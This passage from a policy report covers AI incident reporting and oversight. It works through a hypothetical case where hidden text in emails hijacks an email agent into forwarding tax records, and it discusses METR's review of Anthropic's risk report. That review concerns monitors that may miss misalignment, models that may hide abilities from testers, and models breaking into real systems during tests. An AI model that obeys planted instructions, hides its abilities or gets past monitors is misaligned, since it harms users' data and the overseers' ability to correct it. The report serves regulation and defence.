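| NIST SP 800-218A | Any developer that chooses to follow it | Secure development practices | Nothing to a regulator | None |
| China's vulnerability rules | Providers of network products in China | Records of reports received, for six months | All vulnerabilities in their products: two days | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law |

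### One exploited flaw, several authorities

Suppose a Californian developer sells an email agent as a desktop app in the EU and California. The agent runs on the developer's own model, which is among the most capable, and the developer has signed the Code. At 9 a.m. Irish time on Monday 12 April 2027, the developer's staff confirm that criminals are using hidden text in emails to make the agent forward people's tax records. Nobody is physically hurt, but the stolen records include the names and social security numbers of 2,000 Californians, as well as Europeans' data.

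The developer first has to work out which European team to notify. Under the CRA, this is the team in the country where the developer mainly takes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. This developer takes those decisions in California, so the next test is where in the EU it has the most employees. Its largest European office is in Dublin, so it reports to the Irish team. ENISA warns that a notification to the wrong country may be invalid and that the developer may then have to file again.

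On 14 April the developer adds an approval step for messages to new recipients. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's data breach law also apply because the attackers took personal data.

| Latest date in 2027 | Who hears | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April, 9 a.m. | Irish response team and ENISA, which receive the early warning | CRA |
| Soon afterwards | Response teams in other EU countries where the app is available | CRA |
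| 15 April, 9 a.m. | Irish response team and ENISA, which receive the fuller notification | CRA |
| 15 April, 9 a.m. | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR |
| 17 April | AI Office, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | The Code |
| 28 April | Irish response team and ENISA, which receive the final report | CRA |
| 12 May | Affected Californians | California's data breach law |
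| 27 May | California's attorney general, if the letters went out on 12 May | California's data breach law |

The developer should warn European users well before 12 May, because both the CRA and the GDPR require prompt warnings to people at risk. It would do well to warn Californians at the same time, since they can protect themselves only once they know, and they will hear the news anyway.

Under SB 53, a large theft of personal data is not a critical safety incident if nobody is injured and the model has neither caused a catastrophe nor deceived its developer, so the company would not have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The same would be true under New York's law if the company also sold the agent there.

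The AI Office also hears about the attack late, although it supervises the model involved. ENISA does not list it among the recipients of reports under the CRA. If the developer decides that the hijacking does not meet the Code's definition of a serious incident, the AI Office may learn of it from the press.

Four of the reports describe the same events, but each requires different details.

| Fact | CRA | GDPR | The Code | Californian letter |
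|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | Countries where the product is available | Kinds and approximate numbers of people and records | The harm and its victims | The kinds of personal data taken |
| What went wrong | General nature of the flaw and the attack | Nature of the data breach | Chain of events and the model's role; later, a root cause analysis | A general description under the heading "What Happened" |
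| What the company did | Fixes, and steps that users can take | Measures to limit the damage | Its response, and what it recommends that authorities do | Its response, and advice to the reader |

These requirements don't conflict, but staff filling in four forms under pressure could easily contradict themselves. The security team might report 2,000 hijacked accounts while the privacy team reports 9,000 people named in the stolen files. Both numbers could be right, but a regulator who saw both might suspect concealment. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to align their procedures so that one event does not produce inconsistent notifications. The simplest way to do this is to keep one internal timeline, with a source for each figure, and draw every report from it.

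The developer should also track how much detail each recipient gets. It can mark information as sensitive in a CRA notification, but California's attorney general publishes sample copies of breach letters. If a permanent fix is still weeks away, the letter should describe the theft without explaining how the hidden text worked.

The Commission is preparing guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act apply together, including for incident reporting. In June 2026 it told its expert group that it tentatively aimed to adopt the guidance by the end of the year. A common form for the facts that both laws require would help, as would a rule that response teams forward reports about general-purpose models to the AI Office.

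If the attackers had instead used a jailbreak to get instructions for making a pathogen, they would have stolen no personal data and probably exploited no "vulnerability" as the CRA defines it, so none of the deadlines in the table would clearly apply until someone was harmed.

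## How regulators and outside reviewers check the documents

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand AI providers' documents, test their models and fine them. The documents alone cannot show whether a filter or monitoring system works as well as described. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on its own models.

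### What the AI Office can do

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The second power matters for vulnerabilities because the Code does not require a register of them. The Commission could still ask a provider to list the severe jailbreaks reported to the provider in the past year and when each was fixed, if it needed the list to assess compliance.

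A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The Code does not address the limitations of security mitigations, and these requests partly fill that gap. For example, a company whose theft alerts cover only half its machines risks a fine if the AI Office asks which machines are covered and the company leaves out the unprotected half.

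Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. Detailed rules that took effect on 10 August 2026 cover how providers must grant access, how the Commission selects experts and how it protects confidential information. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces these rules.

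An evaluation is the most direct check on a safeguard against jailbreaks, because the experts can attack the safeguard instead of reading about it. But it is a poor check on the security of model weights, because nobody can find out by questioning a model whether its developer has lost track of a copy, and Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for inspecting a data centre.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. For a severe jailbreak, the Commission could request documents, then evaluate the model, then order the provider to improve its filter. Anthropic took 19 days to repair its safeguards and restore Claude Fable 5, so a company that is trying to fix a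 jailbreak will probably finish before the Commission completes these steps. The power is therefore more useful when a company isn't trying to fix the problem.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while one with €200 million could pay up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request or refuses access to its model. Before the Commission decides on a fine, the provider can see the file and comment in writing on the preliminary findings.

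### The first requests

The European Commission describes its informal talks with providers, called technical compliance dialogues, as "a first tool of choice". It held them for a year before its powers took effect and said its use of them would not change in August. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the heading "Simple request for information".

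Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that, according to a Commission spokesman, the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia and concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relies on the news site Euractiv, reports instead that the Commission put the security questions only to selected developers of the most advanced models and sent the 30 or more companies separate requests about copyright.

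Mätzler's account falls between the two because it describes one set of requests, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Probably only the companies with the most capable models had to answer the security questions. But some leading developers received no security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Readers can therefore infer little from the absence of a request about how well a company protects its models.

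Nemko Digital lists four subjects:

- protection of models and their physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- the access that developers give to outside evaluators;
- what developers did about the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how developers monitor the use of their models after release.

The question about recommendations is likely to be the most revealing, because a company cannot easily explain how it responded to a recommendation without describing the weakness behind it. More general descriptions of its security can leave out failures entirely. A full answer would give each recommendation, the company's decision and the date of any fix.

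The Commission has not named the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had replied by publication. OpenAI and Anthropic have since answered the Commission's questions about their 2026 incidents, and the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December. Article 91 does not require the Commission to publish what providers tell it, so the public may learn about other replies only if they lead to an investigation or a fine.

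The AI Office has ways to learn about problems that providers do not disclose. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report, for example, that a filter described in a Model Report had been switched off for a month.

Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. If the Article 55 duties cover 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's drafters assumed, that is about three to eight people per provider, and they have other work besides reading reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

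### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its own safety policy, separately from anything it sends the AI Office. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including one that only its own staff could use. One section concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to sensitive systems might pursue aims its developer did not intend. Misalignment is a different problem from a jailbreak, but some defences against it, such as monitoring and sandboxes, should also catch or contain an agent that an outsider has hijacked.

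Anthropic's case for low risk combines claims about what the models can do, how they tend to behave and what would stop them:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have hidden from testers.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.
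3. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent it in most of the cases considered.

Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the first two claims. It had also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, as rud.is notes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this case for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could not follow an alert through Anthropic's systems or question staff at will. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

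The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An agreement on these grounds may not last long. If Anthropic's next model is much more capable and the monitoring stays the same, the main reason for accepting the risk weakens, even though no safeguard has got worse. The AI Office could have the same problem with a Model Report. A filter that has never been tested with a dangerous model may look adequate until the developer uses it with a more capable one.

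The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since an example of something a monitor missed could help an attacker. But readers need such examples to judge a monitor, and a report without them will tend to make the monitor look better than it is.

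The AI Office can see more than the public can. Signatories must normally send it their Model Reports without redactions, and under Article 91 it could also request an internal risk report if it needed one to assess compliance. But even an unredacted report contains only what the company knows, so an honest report can still be wrong. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed.

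Anthropic commented on METR's review before publication. In response, METR made minor wording changes and improved part of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced it would give METR much wider access, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

### Sound conclusions on weak evidence

METR reviewed other parts of Anthropic's reports in May and November 2026. Both reviews concern the risk that AI could automate research and development, so they do not measure how well Anthropic handles vulnerabilities. But they show how much a reviewer's verdict can depend on material outside the published report.

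| Review | What METR could see | Did METR agree with Anthropic? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The February report and some non-public material | Yes, the risk was very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
| October, misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Yes, as a best guess | Agreement depended mainly on limited abilities |
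| November, automated research | The private August report and extensive internal data | Yes, the risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. A regulator who read only the report could have rejected a correct conclusion, or accepted it for a bad reason.

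The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public description was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have assumed the speed-up was further below two.

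The same thing could happen with a safeguard. The statement "Experts did not find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours" would be true of a filter even if they found one in the 41st hour.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the first step and mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now work at Anthropic, which cannot veto what they publish.

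Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff directly.

For vulnerabilities, the main advantage would be access to the company's own ticket system, because reading documents would not reveal a report that staff had ignored and never mentioned in any of them. An evaluator could pick severe reports at random, trace each one to its fix and retry the attack. If the company had mishandled 10% of them, a sample of 10 would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of including at least one mishandled report. A sample of 30 would raise that to about 96%.

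Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems even before the reviewers start reading. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

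#### Independence and authority

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority there that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

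The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank has no power to dismiss its supervisors. METR's criticisms in October show that an invited reviewer can be blunt even when the company holds a veto, but not what would happen if a reviewer's finding threatened a major release. A legal right of access would deal with this problem better than any promise from the company.

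Financial ties are another problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Anthropic accepts that pooled or government funding would be better, but says it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

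#### Cost

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, a combined average of $400 million a year. Few developers could afford that. A smaller team would cost much less, but there may not be enough qualified people. Placing six evaluators at each of 15 providers would take 90 people, more than twice the number of AI Office staff who worked on safety before enforcement began. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science. Hiring more evaluators will not help much where nobody knows how to run a reliable test.

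Embedding evaluators only at companies whose models depend heavily on safeguards would cost less. An occasional outside test is probably enough for a model that could not do serious harm even without its filter.

#### Secrecy

Even evaluators with full access may be unable to publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

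Some of this secrecy is justified, particularly for security. The need for secrecy is also a good reason to let a regulator see the same evidence, because the AI Office does not compete with anyone and could check an evaluator's reasoning without making the details public.

#### Leaks

Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees adds more people who could leak a list of unfixed weaknesses or have their accounts taken over. Attackers also target evaluators' organisations. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case.

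A developer can reduce the danger by having evaluators work only on its machines and leave working attacks out of their notes. Evaluators should also go through the same background checks as employees. The AI Office is harder to protect in this way because it collects documents from many companies in one place, so it has good reason to ask for the type and effect of a weakness and leave the exact attack with the developer.

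### A common format for reports

Evaluators and regulators would have an easier job if companies recorded the same facts in the same way. Anthropic points out that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Under the Code, each signatory also chooses how to express its estimates of risk. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that puts reports of individual flaws in a standard format, and something similar could work for a company's records of how it handles them.

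A short form would be enough. The company could fill it in from the internal register of severe weaknesses suggested earlier, adding the date it contained each problem. The AI Office would get the entries and the public would get totals. Neither the entries nor the totals would reveal a working attack.

The form should ask for a company's longest repair time as well as its median. A company that fixed nine jailbreaks in two days each but took 200 days to fix the tenth would still report a median of two days. Companies would also need a shared definition of "severe", because otherwise one could improve its figures by classifying difficult cases as minor. No severity scale for jailbreaks has general support, so the first version of the form would have to use a rough test, such as whether the jailbreak defeats a safeguard that the company's Model Report relies on.

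A fixed form could also encourage companies to collect only the information it requires, and new kinds of weakness may not fit it. Revising the form every year and including a box for anything unusual would help, though neither would stop a company from writing as little as possible.

Outside reviews need a standard too, and METR's practice is a good place to start. Its reviews explain what the company had the right to redact and whether it used that right. In the November assessment, METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers never had the missing evidence or the company redacted it.
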